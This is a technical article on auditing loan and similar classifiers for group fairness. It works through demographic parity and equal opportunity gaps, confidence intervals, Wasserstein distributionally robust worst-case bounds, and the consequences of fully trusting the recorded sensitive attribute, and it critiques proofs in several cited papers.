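# Auditing a classifier for group fairness with distributionally robust bounds and a trusted sensitive attribute

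## What a group fairness audit measures and why one sample is not enough

A group fairness audit checks whether an automated decision system treats two groups of people differently, and by how much. Such systems help decide who gets a job, a loan, medication or bail, and auditors usually compare groups that differ in sex, race or age. The auditor may be a regulator, the firm that runs the system or an outside researcher. Each works from a sample that lists people's groups, the decisions they received and, for some measures, how their cases turned out. The audit reduces this sample to one or a few numbers, which depend partly on who happened to be in it. The methods described here are meant to establish what an auditor can still conclude.

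Take a bank that decides on loan applications by computer. For each applicant it holds features X, such as income, existing debt and payment history. A model turns X into a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay, and the bank approves everyone whose score reaches a decision threshold, say 0.7. Score and threshold together make up the classifier h, with h(X) = 1 for an approval and h(X) = 0 for a refusal. The auditor needs two more facts about each person. The sensitive attribute A is the characteristic that defines the groups, here sex, coded 0 and 1. The outcome label Y is what the classifier tries to predict: 1 if the applicant repays, 0 if the applicant defaults. (A real bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so suppose that for this file it lent to everybody.)

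The classifier does not take the sensitive attribute A as an input, and the law often forbids it to. Its decisions can still treat groups differently, because other features can correlate with A closely enough to stand in for it, as Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification* (2020). The auditor therefore examines the decisions themselves.

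### Three versions of the gap

Suppose the file holds 1,000 applicants, 500 in each group.

| | Group 0: approved / total | Group 1: approved / total |
|---|---|---|
| Repay (Y = 1) | 320 / 400 | 190 / 250 |
| Default (Y = 0) | 20 / 100 | 50 / 250 |
| Everyone | 340 / 500 | 240 / 500 |

*Demographic parity* asks for equal approval rates among all applicants. The group gap is

P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1) = 0.68 − 0.48 = 0.20.

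*Equal opportunity* asks for equal approval rates among the people who would repay, that is, equal true positive rates:

P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) = 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04.

*Equalised odds* also compares the groups' false positive rates, which are measured among people who would default. Here the difference is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0. Both differences have to be small, so the gap is the larger of the two in absolute value, 0.04.

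The same classifier on the same file has a gap of 0.20 under one criterion and 0.04 under the other. The gaps differ because the groups have different base rates, the share of each group whose true label is positive. In group 0, 80% would repay, compared with 50% in group 1. A perfect classifier, which approved exactly the people who would repay, would have an equal opportunity gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of 0.30. No statistical method can determine which criterion is right, so the auditor first chooses one, along with a tolerance ε, the largest gap they will accept.

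All three criteria share one algebraic form, which Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, use to treat them together. Write S₀ and S₁ for the two sets of people under comparison, and p₀ and p₁ for their shares of the whole file. The gap is then the average, over everyone, of

h(X) × ( 1[person in S₀] / p₀ − 1[person in S₁] / p₁ ),

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For equal opportunity in the bank's file, p₀ = 0.40 and p₁ = 0.25. Each approved repayer in group 0 therefore counts +2.5 and each in group 1 counts −4, and the total, 800 − 760 = 40, divided by 1,000 people gives 0.04 again. The formula makes one thing easy to see: the smaller the set, the more a single person moves the gap.

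### Noise in the sample

Had the bank drawn a different 1,000 applicants from the same population, every count in the table would have come out a little differently. This is sampling noise, and it exists even if neither the population nor the classifier ever changes. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, derive a large-sample confidence interval for it. For two groups of n₀ and n₁ people with approval rates r₀ and r₁, their 95% interval comes to

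gap ± 1.96 × √( r₀(1 − r₀)/n₀ + r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ ).

For the bank's demographic parity gap this gives 0.20 ± 0.06, so the difference is hard to attribute to chance. The equal opportunity gap is 0.04 ± 0.07, an interval that includes both zero and 0.10. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, it would be 0.04 ± 0.02, which excludes zero. An auditor who looked only at the 0.04 estimate would reach the same verdict in both cases.

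Gaps in true positive rates tend to be noisier than gaps in acceptance rates because, as *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) explains, the true positive rate uses only the people with a positive label rather than everyone in the test set.

Auditors still commonly compare the bare figure with a fixed threshold. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes how this leads to false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones. Ferrara and colleagues found examples of each. They split COMPAS, a dataset on US criminal defendants, at random into training and test parts 20 times, trained a new classifier each time, and flagged any group whose demographic parity gap exceeded 0.1. One small group, defined by a combination of attributes such as race, age and sex, was flagged in roughly half of the splits, whereas their interval-based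 verdict on it was the same in all 20. On Adult, a US census dataset about income, they found a large group whose gap stayed under 0.1, so it was not flagged, although its interval excluded zero.

Ehyaei and colleagues ran a broader experiment, measuring all three criteria on eight datasets whose subjects include census income, bank marketing, medical spending, law school admissions and home equity credit. In the retraining version, they drew 1,000 people, trained a classifier on them and computed the gaps, and repeated this 10,000 times. In the fixed-model version, they trained one classifier per dataset and redrew only the 1,000 people on whom they measured it, again 10,000 times. (Their appendix instead lists 1,000 runs, with samples balanced between the two groups.) They plot the results as bands, which are wide in both versions. They single out HELOC, a dataset of applicants for home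 equity lines of credit, as highly variable. Its two groups are people above and below the median age.

Some of this result follows from sample size alone. If a fixed classifier approves about half of each of two groups of 500, the formula above gives ± 0.06 for demographic parity. If half of each group has a positive label, it gives about ± 0.09 for equal opportunity. With 100,000 people, these margins would be a tenth as large. The fixed-model bands are therefore a fair warning to anyone who audits on 1,000 people, but a much weaker one to a large lender with its full records.

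The retraining version adds another source of variation, since each draw also produces a different classifier. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) reports a COMPAS model, trained on resampled data, with false positive rates of 0.201 for one racial group and 0.101 for the other. Another such model, reported in the thesis version, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), had the opposite disparity, with rates of 0.179 and 0.214. Averaged over many such models, the disparity nearly disappeared. A single run is therefore weak evidence for recommending a training method. This variation matters less to an auditor judging a single deployed classifier, because applicants will face that classifier and not an average of many.

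### A population that changes

Every sample in the Ehyaei experiment came from the same file, so the experiment demonstrates sampling noise but provides little evidence about what happens when the population changes. Collecting more data reduces sampling noise but does not correct for a change in the population.

Suppose that 30 of the 190 approved repayers in group 1 cleared the 0.7 threshold only narrowly, and that a local employer then cuts their wages by 500 dollars a year. All 30 would still repay, but their scores now fall just under the threshold and the bank refuses them. The approval rate among repayers in group 1 drops from 190/250 = 0.76 to 160/250 = 0.64, and the equal opportunity gap rises from 0.04 to 0.16, even though the classifier, the group sizes and the base rates have not changed. An audit of the previous year's applicants would not have revealed this increase, even with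 a sample of ten million.

In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) ask whether a predictor that is fair on one distribution will still be fair on another that differs from it by no more than some bound. The sources of change they list include uncertainty in the original training data, people who adapt their behaviour to the deployed system, environments that drift, and the use of a ready-made model in a new setting. An auditor can rarely say in advance which of these will occur or in what form, but can set a limit on the size of the change and look for the most damaging change within that limit.

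This is the approach of distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics that Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann survey in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024). In its general form a decision-maker picks the decision x that minimises

the maximum, over all distributions Q in a set 𝒫, of the expected loss under Q.

The ambiguity set 𝒫 contains the distributions that the decision-maker regards as possible. Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Sets defined this way are very loose, because very different distributions can share a mean and variance. Researchers later defined the set as a neighbourhood around the observed data, with a radius they could tune. At radius zero, the set contains only the empirical distribution, and the problem reduces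 to ordinary optimization on the observed data.

An audit of a fixed classifier needs only the inner maximum, with the group gap in place of the loss. There is no decision to optimise because the bank has already built its model.

### How far apart two populations are

Defining a neighbourhood around a distribution requires a way to measure the distance between distributions. Work in this area usually uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

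Suppose half the applicants in population P earn 20 (thousand dollars) and half earn 40, while in population Q half earn 22 and half earn 40. If we measure each person's move by the change in income, the distance between P and Q is the smallest average change that turns P into Q. Moving the lower half from 20 to 22 and leaving the rest alone gives an average change of ½ × 2 = 1. Moving the lower half up to 40 and the upper half down to 22 also produces Q, but the average change is ½ × 20 + ½ × 18 = 19. The distance is therefore 1.

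The general definition replaces "one way to turn P into Q" with a transport plan π, a joint distribution that states how much mass travels from each point z to each point z′:

W_q(P, Q) = ( minimum over plans π of the average of c(z, z′)^q )^(1/q).

Here z stands for a whole record (X, A, Y), and c is the cost of changing one record into another. The exponent q, at least 1, controls how heavily long moves count. With q = 1, which Taskesen and colleagues use, the distance is the plain average from the example. With q = 2, the example gives √(½ × 4) ≈ 1.41. As q grows without limit, only the longest move matters, and the distance approaches 2. The cost c must cover changes in group and label as well as in income. Most fairness audits set the cost of changing group or label to infinity, so that only the features can move.

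The ambiguity ball of radius δ around P is the set of all distributions Q with W_q(P, Q) ≤ δ. In practice, the centre is the audit sample, with each of its N people given weight 1/N. The worst-case gap is the largest absolute gap under any distribution in the ball. If it does not exceed the tolerance ε, the auditor has a certificate that no population within distance δ of the centre gives this classifier a gap above ε.

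The wage cut shows that even a small radius can matter. It lowered the incomes of 30 of the 1,000 applicants by 500 dollars each. With income as the only feature that changes and q = 1, the distance from the original file is at most 30 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.015 thousand dollars, or 15 dollars per applicant. Any ball around the original file with at least that radius therefore contains a population with an equal opportunity gap of 0.16. The classifier's decision depends only on which side of the threshold a person falls, so small changes confined to people near the threshold can have a large effect on the gap.

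A common alternative defines the neighbourhood with an f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Around a sample, this neighbourhood typically allows only new weights on the people already observed, so it cannot include an applicant with an income that does not appear in the file. Ehyaei and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance because it accounts for how similar two applicants are and still makes sense when two distributions have no points in common.

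### The auditor's two questions

Taskesen and colleagues note that whether a classifier looks discriminatory to a regulator may depend critically on the test data used. They propose two remedies, which address different questions.

The worst-case gap over the ball bounds how large the gap could become if the population differed somewhat from the sample. Taskesen and colleagues also compute the smallest gap in the ball. If even that exceeds the tolerance, the classifier fails the audit for every population in the ball. A hypothesis test instead checks whether the observed gap is more than chance, given that the auditor saw only N people. It assumes the classifier is fair in the population and measures whether the sample is too far from fairness for that assumption to be believable.

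One answer can be reassuring while the other is worrying. The bank's equal opportunity gap of 0.04 is well within the range that chance produces among 1,000 applicants, yet a shift of 15 dollars per applicant raises it to 0.16. A lender with a million applicants might find a gap of 0.005 that is certainly not due to chance, but have so few applicants near the threshold that no modest shift could push the gap past 0.05.

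## What it means to trust the sensitive attribute

In the bank example only incomes have moved so far. To put a price on changes of group and label as well, Taskesen and colleagues use the cost

c((x, a, y), (x′, a′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖ + κ_A |a − a′| + κ_Y |y − y′|.

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two feature vectors, κ_A is the penalty for changing the recorded group, and κ_Y is the penalty for changing the label. Each penalty is a positive number or infinity, in the same units as the feature distance. If the bank measures income in thousands of dollars and sets κ_A = 5, then moving a record from group 0 to group 1 counts as much as changing that applicant's income by 5,000 dollars.

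Taskesen and colleagues interpret κ_A, the penalty for changing A, as the degree of trust in A. The larger κ_A is, the fewer group changes fit inside a ball of a given radius. Setting both κ_A and the label's penalty κ_Y to infinity, as is usual in fairness audits, expresses what they call absolute trust.

Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness*, adopt this full trust to test whether a logistic classifier gives the two groups the same average score among people with the same label. Si, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections*, adopt it for a test that works on the yes-or-no decisions themselves. Ehyaei and colleagues adopt it for their certificate. They write the cost slightly differently, charging the same infinite price for any change of group, which also suits attributes with more than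 two values. (With three groups coded 0, 1 and 2 and a finite price, the formula above would charge twice as much for a move from 0 to 2 as for a move from 0 to 1, which makes little sense for race.)

### Why the proportions cannot change

Because the distance is infinite whenever probability mass changes group or label, every distribution at a finite distance from the centre of the ball has exactly the same group-by-label proportions as the centre. This result is Lemma 3.2 in the paper on the test for probabilistic fairness and part of Proposition 3 in Ehyaei and colleagues' paper.

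The bank's file has four cells: repayers in group 0 (0.40 of the file), defaulters in group 0 (0.10), repayers in group 1 (0.25) and defaulters in group 1 (0.25). Suppose a population Q has different proportions. Both sets of proportions add up to 1, so at least one cell must make up a larger share of Q than of the file. Say repayers in group 0 make up 0.41 of Q.

Any transport plan that turns the file into Q must raise that cell's share from 0.40 to 0.41. The extra 0.01 has to come from other cells, so its group, label or both must change. Moving that mass has an infinite transport cost, which makes the plan's average cost infinite. Since this is true of every plan, the distance from the file to Q is also infinite. The same would be true of any smaller discrepancy, such as a share of 0.4001 in Q.

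Ehyaei and colleagues go on to describe exactly what the ball contains. A distribution Q belongs to the ball of radius δ around P if it has the same proportions as P and if

the sum over the four cells of (share of the cell) × W_q(Q in the cell, P in the cell)^q is at most δ^q.

The reason is that a plan with finite cost never crosses from one cell to another, so it splits into four separate plans, and its total cost is their weighted sum. (The proof that Ehyaei and colleagues give relies on a duality formula that is correct for q = 1 but not for larger q. The splitting argument works for every q.)

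The wage cut from the previous section fits this formula. It averaged 60 dollars among group 1's repayers, who make up a quarter of the file, which gives the same 15 dollars per applicant as before. With those 15 dollars per applicant, the auditor could instead shift the wages of group 0's defaulters, who make up a tenth of the file, by an average of 150 dollars.

### From a ratio to a linear expression

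Fixed proportions make the worst-case gap much easier to compute. Under a distribution Q, the true positive rate of group 1 is

Q(h(X) = 1, A = 1, Y = 1) / Q(A = 1, Y = 1).

If the proportions can vary, the gap is a difference between two ratios whose numerators and denominators both depend on Q. Such a gap can be zero in each of two populations but nonzero when they are combined. Suppose one town has 400 repayers in group 0 and 100 in group 1, and the bank approves 90% of each. A second town of the same size has 100 repayers in group 0 and 400 in group 1, and the bank approves 50% of each. The equal opportunity gap is zero in each town, but across both towns the bank approves 410 of 500 repayers in group 0 and 290 of 500 in group 1, a gap of 0.24.

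The set of distributions under which the classifier is fair is not convex, because the classifier can be fair under two distributions but unfair under a mixture of them. Taskesen and colleagues list this among the main obstacles to building their test.

Holding the proportions constant removes the obstacle. Approved repayers in the bank's two groups then have weights of +2.5 and −4 under every distribution in the ball. This makes the gap linear in Q, so the gap of a mixture of distributions is the same mixture of their individual gaps. There are well-developed methods for maximising a linear expression over a Wasserstein ball.

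This also has a geometric explanation. Taskesen and colleagues divide the set of fair distributions into slices, one for each possible combination of proportions. Linear equations describe each slice but not the whole set. With infinite penalties, only the slice with the sample's proportions lies at a finite distance, so the test has to search only that one. Si and colleagues take the same step in one line of a proof. This leaves a linear program whose only unknowns are the fractions of each person's weight that cross the decision boundary.

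The gap is linear because the proportions are fixed, and an auditor can fix them without making κ_A and κ_Y infinite. In their work on fair classification, Taskesen and colleagues allow both to be finite and separately require every distribution in the ball to keep the sample's proportions. Records can then change group, but every cell must receive as much mass as it loses.

Their worst-case gap still comes from solving linear programs, each with N + 5 unknowns, six constraints per person, and a requirement that one unknown not be negative. The bank's file gives 1,005 unknowns and about 6,000 constraints, a small problem for ordinary software. Fully trusting the sensitive attribute reduces the computation further, to little more than sorting the applicants, and the paper presents this assumption as a way to get the bounds "even faster".

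Taskesen and colleagues justify fixing the proportions by citing earlier work in which similar restrictions eliminated unrealistic distributions and often improved the resulting classifiers. This argument is good for training a classifier but weaker for an audit, where the classifier already exists and the question is which populations it might be used on. For example, one group's share of an applicant pool could realistically be 51% instead of 50%.

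### Three claims in one assumption

An auditor who sets both prices to infinity makes three claims at once:

- The recorded groups are right.
- The recorded labels are right.
- The population of interest has the same group-by-label proportions as the centre of the ball.

The claims about groups and labels concern people already in the file, while the claim about proportions concerns a population that may include none of them. The claims are tied together because a transport plan moves weight between records regardless of the reason. The penalty κ_A for changing a repayer's record from group 0 to group 1 is the same whether the change corrects a mistake or represents an applicant next year who has the same income but belongs to group 1.

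When the centre is the audit sample, the claim about proportions is almost always at least slightly false. If the population's shares are 0.40, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.25, a random sample of 1,000 people will match all four exactly about once in 25,000 draws. In every other draw, the population is at an infinite distance from the sample, even if every record is correct.

Four cases help to keep the claims apart.

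Suppose a clerk records a repayer from group 1 as a member of group 0. The file then lists 400 repayers in group 0 and 250 in group 1, when it should list 399 and 251. Because these counts differ, the corrected file is at an infinite distance from the auditor's. The ball therefore excludes the corrected file, even though it includes populations whose incomes differ from the sample's.

If the clerk also makes the opposite mistake with another repayer, the proportions are correct even though two records are wrong. The corrected file is then at a finite distance, because swapping two people's groups has the same effect on the distribution as swapping their features. If one earns 30,000 dollars and the other 50,000, and their other features are the same, the distance is at most 2 × 20,000 / 1,000 = 40 dollars per applicant. So a ball of fully trusted records can cover some errors by accident,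 if they balance.

An applicant who declines to state a group leaves no recorded value to trust, and the cost function has no entry for a blank. Taskesen and colleagues assume that the test data have no missing values, but in practice the auditor has to handle the blank somehow. Filling in a guess puts the claim about groups in doubt, because the guess may be wrong. Dropping the person shifts the proportions, even if the remaining records are all right. If 50 of the 250 repayers in group 1 declined, dropping them would reduce that cell from 0.25 of the file to 200/950, or 0.21.

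The applicant pool can change while the records stay accurate. Next year, 550 of every 1,000 applicants might come from group 1 instead of 500, or a recession might raise the default rate in both groups. If every group and label is still recorded correctly, only the claim about proportions fails, and both populations lie outside every ball around this year's file.

When a category is contested, it may be unclear what a correct record would be. Two lenders can each follow their own rules faithfully and still classify an applicant of mixed parentage differently, and the applicant might give a third answer. Setting an infinite transport cost on changing the attribute then mainly reflects the auditor's decision to keep one rule, rather than the accuracy of the records. A different rule would reclassify many people at once and usually change the group proportions, which the infinite cost holds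 fixed, so enlarging the radius doesn't help. A better approach is to recode the file under each plausible rule and audit each version separately.

### Trusting the attribute without letting the classifier use it

Only the auditor needs to trust A. The classifier takes only the features X in all four papers and at the bank, while the auditor relies on the recorded groups to sort the decisions.

Ehyaei and colleagues say that their method works whether or not the classifier uses A. They analyse the case where it does not because of legal and policy limits, such as the European Union's rules on special categories of personal data and Title VII, the US law on employment discrimination. They add that excluding A for this reason is not "fairness through unawareness", which means trying to make a classifier fair by hiding the group from it. Taskesen and colleagues apply that phrase to classifiers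 that do not use A, but the disagreement is mostly about terminology, since they also warn that hiding the group does not prevent unfair decisions.

If the classifier ignores A, changing someone's recorded group changes which group they count toward in the comparison, but not the decision. If the classifier uses A, the change can also alter the decision. Suppose the bank required a score of 0.70 for group 0 and 0.65 for group 1. Moving an applicant with a score of 0.68 from group 0 to group 1 would then turn a refusal into an approval. An infinite κ_A rules out both effects.

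### The reasons given for full trust

The reason authors state most directly is computational. Taskesen and colleagues write that they assumed absolute trust to simplify the computation, and it does simplify their test. But fixed proportions are enough to make the gap linear, so this is mainly an argument for fixing the proportions, not evidence that anyone's recorded group is right. Even fixed proportions are not strictly necessary. Only two shares enter the equal opportunity gap, those of the repayers in each group, so an auditor could solve the linear problem repeatedly over a grid of values for the two, which would be slower but still practical for a bank's file.

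The other stated reason is convention. Taskesen and colleagues call the restriction common in the literature on fair machine learning. Ehyaei and colleagues describe their whole list of assumptions as "standard and mild", though the others concern matters such as how smooth the classifier's score is and how densely people cluster near the decision boundary. For the infinite penalties, they cite earlier papers, including the 2020 work on fair classification, which treats full trust as a special case and sets both penalties to 0.5 in its experiments with real data. Si and colleagues include the infinite penalties without arguing for them. A convention among researchers can't establish whether a particular bank recorded its applicants' groups correctly. To judge that, an auditor has to find out how the data were collected.

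A better defence of an infinite κ_A is that a finite one requires the auditor to decide how large a difference in, say, income is equivalent to a difference in sex. That choice has no natural answer, and it gives the auditor one more number to adjust. Taskesen and colleagues caution that the outcome of their test depends on the chosen metric, and they recommend prohibiting anyone from tuning the metric to get a favourable result. Infinite weights remove two of the numbers that someone could tune. They also assume that the attribute is recorded correctly, which is close to true for some attributes, such as age band when the bank has checked each applicant's date of birth.

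Infinite penalties, however, make it easier to certify a classifier. Raising a penalty can increase the distance between two distributions but never reduce it, so at a given radius, every distribution in the ball under full trust is also in the ball with finite penalties. The worst-case gap under full trust is therefore the same or smaller. A classifier can pass at κ_A = ∞ and fail at κ_A = 5 on the same file, with the same radius and tolerance. Taskesen and colleagues warn users of their test that the recorded groups and labels may be corrupted, and leave a version that can withstand such corruption to future research.

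## What the bound guarantees about the population

An auditor computes the worst-case gap from the audit sample but wants to bound the gap in the population. The usual way to do this is to make the ball around the sample large enough to contain the population's distribution P. If P lies within distance δ of the sample, its gap cannot exceed the worst-case gap, which is the maximum over all distributions in the ball.

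For the argument to hold, the radius must be large enough to capture P with high probability. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, attribute this approach to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018), who relied on a theorem about how fast a sample approaches its population in Wasserstein distance as the sample grows. The required radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of the data, roughly the number of features. With ten features, halving the radius requires about 1,000 times as many people.

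### Why the ball misses the population under full trust

This argument fails under full trust. Unless the sample matches the population's group-by-label proportions exactly, the population is infinitely far from the sample, so no finite radius includes it. More data makes this worse because an exact match becomes less likely. For the bank, the chance falls from about one in 25,000 with 1,000 people to about one in 25 million with 100,000.

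Proposition 11 in the appendix of Ehyaei and colleagues nevertheless claims that, under full trust, a ball of suitable radius contains the population with high probability. The proof splits the distance between sample and population into separate distances within the cells. That step is valid only if the two have the same proportions, so the proposition is false as stated. (The printed formula for the radius also has its confidence term upside down, so that demanding more confidence gives a smaller ball.)

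The bound can be repaired by reweighting the population so that its cells have the sample's proportions, while the distribution of features within each cell stays the same. The reweighted population is at a finite distance from the sample. It has the same equal opportunity and equalised odds gaps as the real population, because true and false positive rates depend on the distribution of features within each cell, not on the cell's size. For demographic parity, the auditor can drop the labels, which don't affect that gap, and reweight only the two groups. The largest gap within a ball that contains the reweighted population therefore bounds the real population's gap. However, the radius still shrinks only as N^(−1/d), so the bound is very loose for a bank with dozens of features.

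### A guarantee that does not need containment

Containment would bound the average of every possible function at once, which is more than an auditor needs to bound one gap. Le and Malick instead compare the sample and population versions of the worst-case average directly, and the radius they need shrinks as 1/√N regardless of the number of features.

Ehyaei and colleagues adapt this result to fairness in their Theorem 4. Write f for one person's contribution to the gap, so that the average of f over a population is its gap, and let σ be the probability of failure that the auditor will accept. If

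N > 16(α + β)² / ρ₀² and N > α² / δ²,

then with probability at least 1 − σ,

the largest average of f within distance δ of the sample ≥ the average of f in the population.

The inequality holds for every classifier in the family at once, so in principle an auditor could use it even on a classifier that the bank trained on the audit sample. The inequality bounds the gap in only one direction, so the auditor applies it again with the groups swapped to bound the absolute gap.

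The constant ρ₀ measures how far people are from the most extreme gap possible. For each classifier, we add the average distance (to the power q) of people in group 0 from approval and the average distance of people in group 1 from refusal. The smallest such sum in the family is ρ₀. Le and Malick call the corresponding quantity in their paper the critical radius. At any larger radius, the worst case for some model is the largest value the function can take, whatever the data. For an audit, that would mean a worst-case gap of 1.

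The condition N > α²/δ² is the same as δ > α/√N, which looks like the fast 1/√N rate. The appendix gives the constants:

α = 48 (2 + 1/λ₀) ( L/δ + (2/λ₀) √(2 log(4/σ)) )

β = 96L/(δλ₀) + (48/λ₀) √(2 log(4/σ))

L = (2√π · DqM/c) · max(1/p₀, 1/p₁)^((q+1)/q) · √K

Here K is the number of parameters in the classifier, and D is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters. M is the most the score can change per unit change in the parameters, and c is the smallest slope of the score near the decision boundary. As before, p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the two sets of people being compared.

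The radius δ appears in α because the theorem that Ehyaei and colleagues borrow requires continuous functions, and f jumps when an applicant crosses the threshold. They replace the jump with a ramp whose width is proportional to δ, so a smaller radius makes the ramp steeper and raises α. The radius therefore shrinks only as N^(−1/4), as they state, so halving it takes 16 times as many people.

Even that holds only for q = 1. Le and Malick limit the average of the distance raised to the power q, so their radius corresponds to δ^q. With q = 2, the condition should be δ² > α/√N. The radius then shrinks as N^(−1/6), and halving it takes 64 times as many people.

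Small groups make the condition much harder to meet. With q = 1, L grows with the square of 1/p for the smaller set, so halving that set's share multiplies the required N by about 16. For an ordinary confidence interval, the same halving only about doubles the number of people needed.

An auditor could not calculate α, because the proof shows by contradiction that a suitable λ₀ exists but gives no value for it. The proof also assumes that the largest absolute value of f is 1. In the bank's equal opportunity audit it is 4, so the printed constants are too small. More fundamentally, Le and Malick assume a finite, continuous cost on whole records. Ehyaei and colleagues restate that assumption for the feature distance alone, then apply the theorem with infinite costs for changing group or label. The method may well extend to this case, but they do not prove it.

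### Known or estimated proportions

The weights in f are 1/p₀ and 1/p₁. In Theorem 4, p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of the population, and the proof treats them as fixed and known. The algorithm that Ehyaei and colleagues provide for auditors uses the groups' shares of the sample instead, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to the number an auditor computes.

The difference can be as large as ordinary sampling noise. Repayers in group 1 make up a quarter of the bank's population, and in samples of 1,000 that share has a standard error of 0.014, or 5.5% of its value. Using the population's share in the weights adds an error of about 0.04 to group 1's term in the gap, which is more than the standard error of that group's true positive rate, 0.027.

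The theorem fails for a bank that approves everyone if f is weighted by the population's shares. The bank's gap in the population is zero. Suppose repayers in groups 0 and 1 make up 0.39 and 0.26 of the sample, but 0.40 and 0.25 of the population. The sample average of f is then 0.39/0.40 − 0.26/0.25 = −0.065. No change in incomes can raise it, because the classifier refuses nobody, so the worst-case figure is below the population's gap. About half of all samples err in this direction. With the sample's own shares, the figure is exactly zero. The theorem therefore has to exclude such classifiers or use estimated shares.

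### The population today and after a shift

The right-hand side of the inequality in Theorem 4 is the gap in the current population, although the theorem's heading includes the words "under distribution shift". For the bound to cover next year's applicants as well, the worst-case gap around the sample has to be at least as large as the worst-case gap around the population.

If the sample is within r of the (reweighted) population, then by the triangle inequality every distribution within δ − r of that population is within δ of the sample, so the bound would cover it. For example, if the radius δ is 15 dollars per applicant and r is 5 dollars, then 5 dollars of the radius account for sampling error and the other 10 cover changes in the population.

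*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion without containment. With high probability, the worst case at radius ρ around the sample covers every distribution whose squared distance from the population is at most ρ(ρ − ρ_N), where ρ_N shrinks as 1/√N. For example, if ρ = 0.05 and ρ_N = 0.01, it covers shifts of up to about 0.045. But the result assumes twice-differentiable functions and a squared Euclidean cost, so it does not apply to yes-or-no decisions under full trust.

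Proposition 5 of Ehyaei and colleagues makes the opposite comparison. If δ < ρ₀/4 and N exceeds both 16α²/ρ₀² and α²/(ρ₀/4 − δ)², then with probability at least 1 − σ,

the worst-case gap within δ of the sample ≤ the worst-case gap within δ + α/√N of the population.

The proposition limits how far the sample figure can overstate the worst-case gap. If a classifier fails the audit, some population only slightly more than δ away from the real one has a gap as large as the sample figure. The proposition does not guarantee that the figure is large enough to protect anyone, because a method that always reported a worst-case gap of zero would also satisfy it.

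Directly after the proposition, however, the paper presents a rule for choosing the radius as its equivalent: use δ + α/√N on the sample "to upper-bound the population worst-case by the empirical one". That rule requires

the worst-case gap within δ + α/√N of the sample ≥ the worst-case gap within δ of the population.

Neither Proposition 5 nor Theorem 4 implies this. Enlarging the sample's ball to allow for sampling error is sensible, and Azizian and colleagues prove a supporting result for smooth functions, but the rule remains unproved for a fairness audit under full trust.

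### The HELOC experiment

Ehyaei and colleagues also test the bound on HELOC, the credit-line dataset. As in their retraining experiment, they drew 1,000 people and trained a new classifier 10,000 times, here a support vector machine (SVM, a standard type of classifier). Each time they computed the SVM's gap on the sample, its worst-case gap with δ = 0.01 and q = 2, and its "true" gap, meaning its gap on the full dataset. (Their appendix lists δ = 0.001 and 1,000 runs.)

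They report that the worst-case gap "typically exceeds" the true gap "with high probability". They plot the differences but give no coverage rate, although 10,000 runs would have been enough to estimate a rate near 95% to within half a percentage point.

The experiment treats the full dataset as the population, so it covers sampling error but not later changes in the applicants. It also splits the groups at the median age, which makes them nearly equal in size, so it does not test the harder case of a small minority group.

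The experiment does not confirm Theorem 4 either, because its settings are far outside the theorem's conditions. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the printed condition requires α to be below 0.32. But the L/δ term alone makes α at least 190,000 × DM/c, where DM/c limits how far the decision boundary can move as the parameters vary. The condition could therefore hold only if training could move the boundary by no more than about two millionths of a unit. If the worst-case gap usually exceeded the true gap on HELOC, the likely reason is that many people were close enough to the boundary for the effect of a 0.01 radius to exceed the sampling noise.

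### Comparison with an ordinary confidence interval

For a single deployed classifier and a fresh audit sample, a confidence interval is a much simpler way to bound the population's own gap. It requires no distance, constants or assumptions about the slope of the score. Suppose the sample has 100 people from a minority and 900 from a majority, and the classifier accepts half of each. The minority's acceptance rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, and the 95% interval for the gap is about ± 0.10.

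A worst-case bound with a fixed radius can be much wider or narrower than the sampling noise. Suppose q = 1 and the radius is 10 dollars per applicant, which allows 10,000 dollars of income changes in total. If ten accepted minority applicants are each 500 dollars above the threshold, these changes can cause all ten to be refused, which moves the gap by 0.10. If the nearest applicants on either side of the threshold are 5,000 dollars from it in both groups, only two decisions can change, and the gap moves by at most 0.02. The sampling noise is the same in both cases, but the bound in the second case covers only a fifth of it.

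*Sequential fairness auditing with limited output access* (2026) extends the sampling approach by having auditors query the system a few cases at a time and stop once they have strong enough evidence that it meets or violates a stated tolerance. The method covers demographic parity and equal opportunity and needs no radius. Like the confidence interval, it applies to the population the auditor samples from, not to a later one.

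An auditor can also combine an interval with a worst-case bound. When q is infinite, no applicant may move by more than δ. In the worst case for group 1, the classifier refuses everyone in that group who is within δ of refusal and approves everyone in group 0 who is within δ of approval. The formula Ehyaei and colleagues derive for this case amounts to a difference between two proportions, so the usual interval applies.

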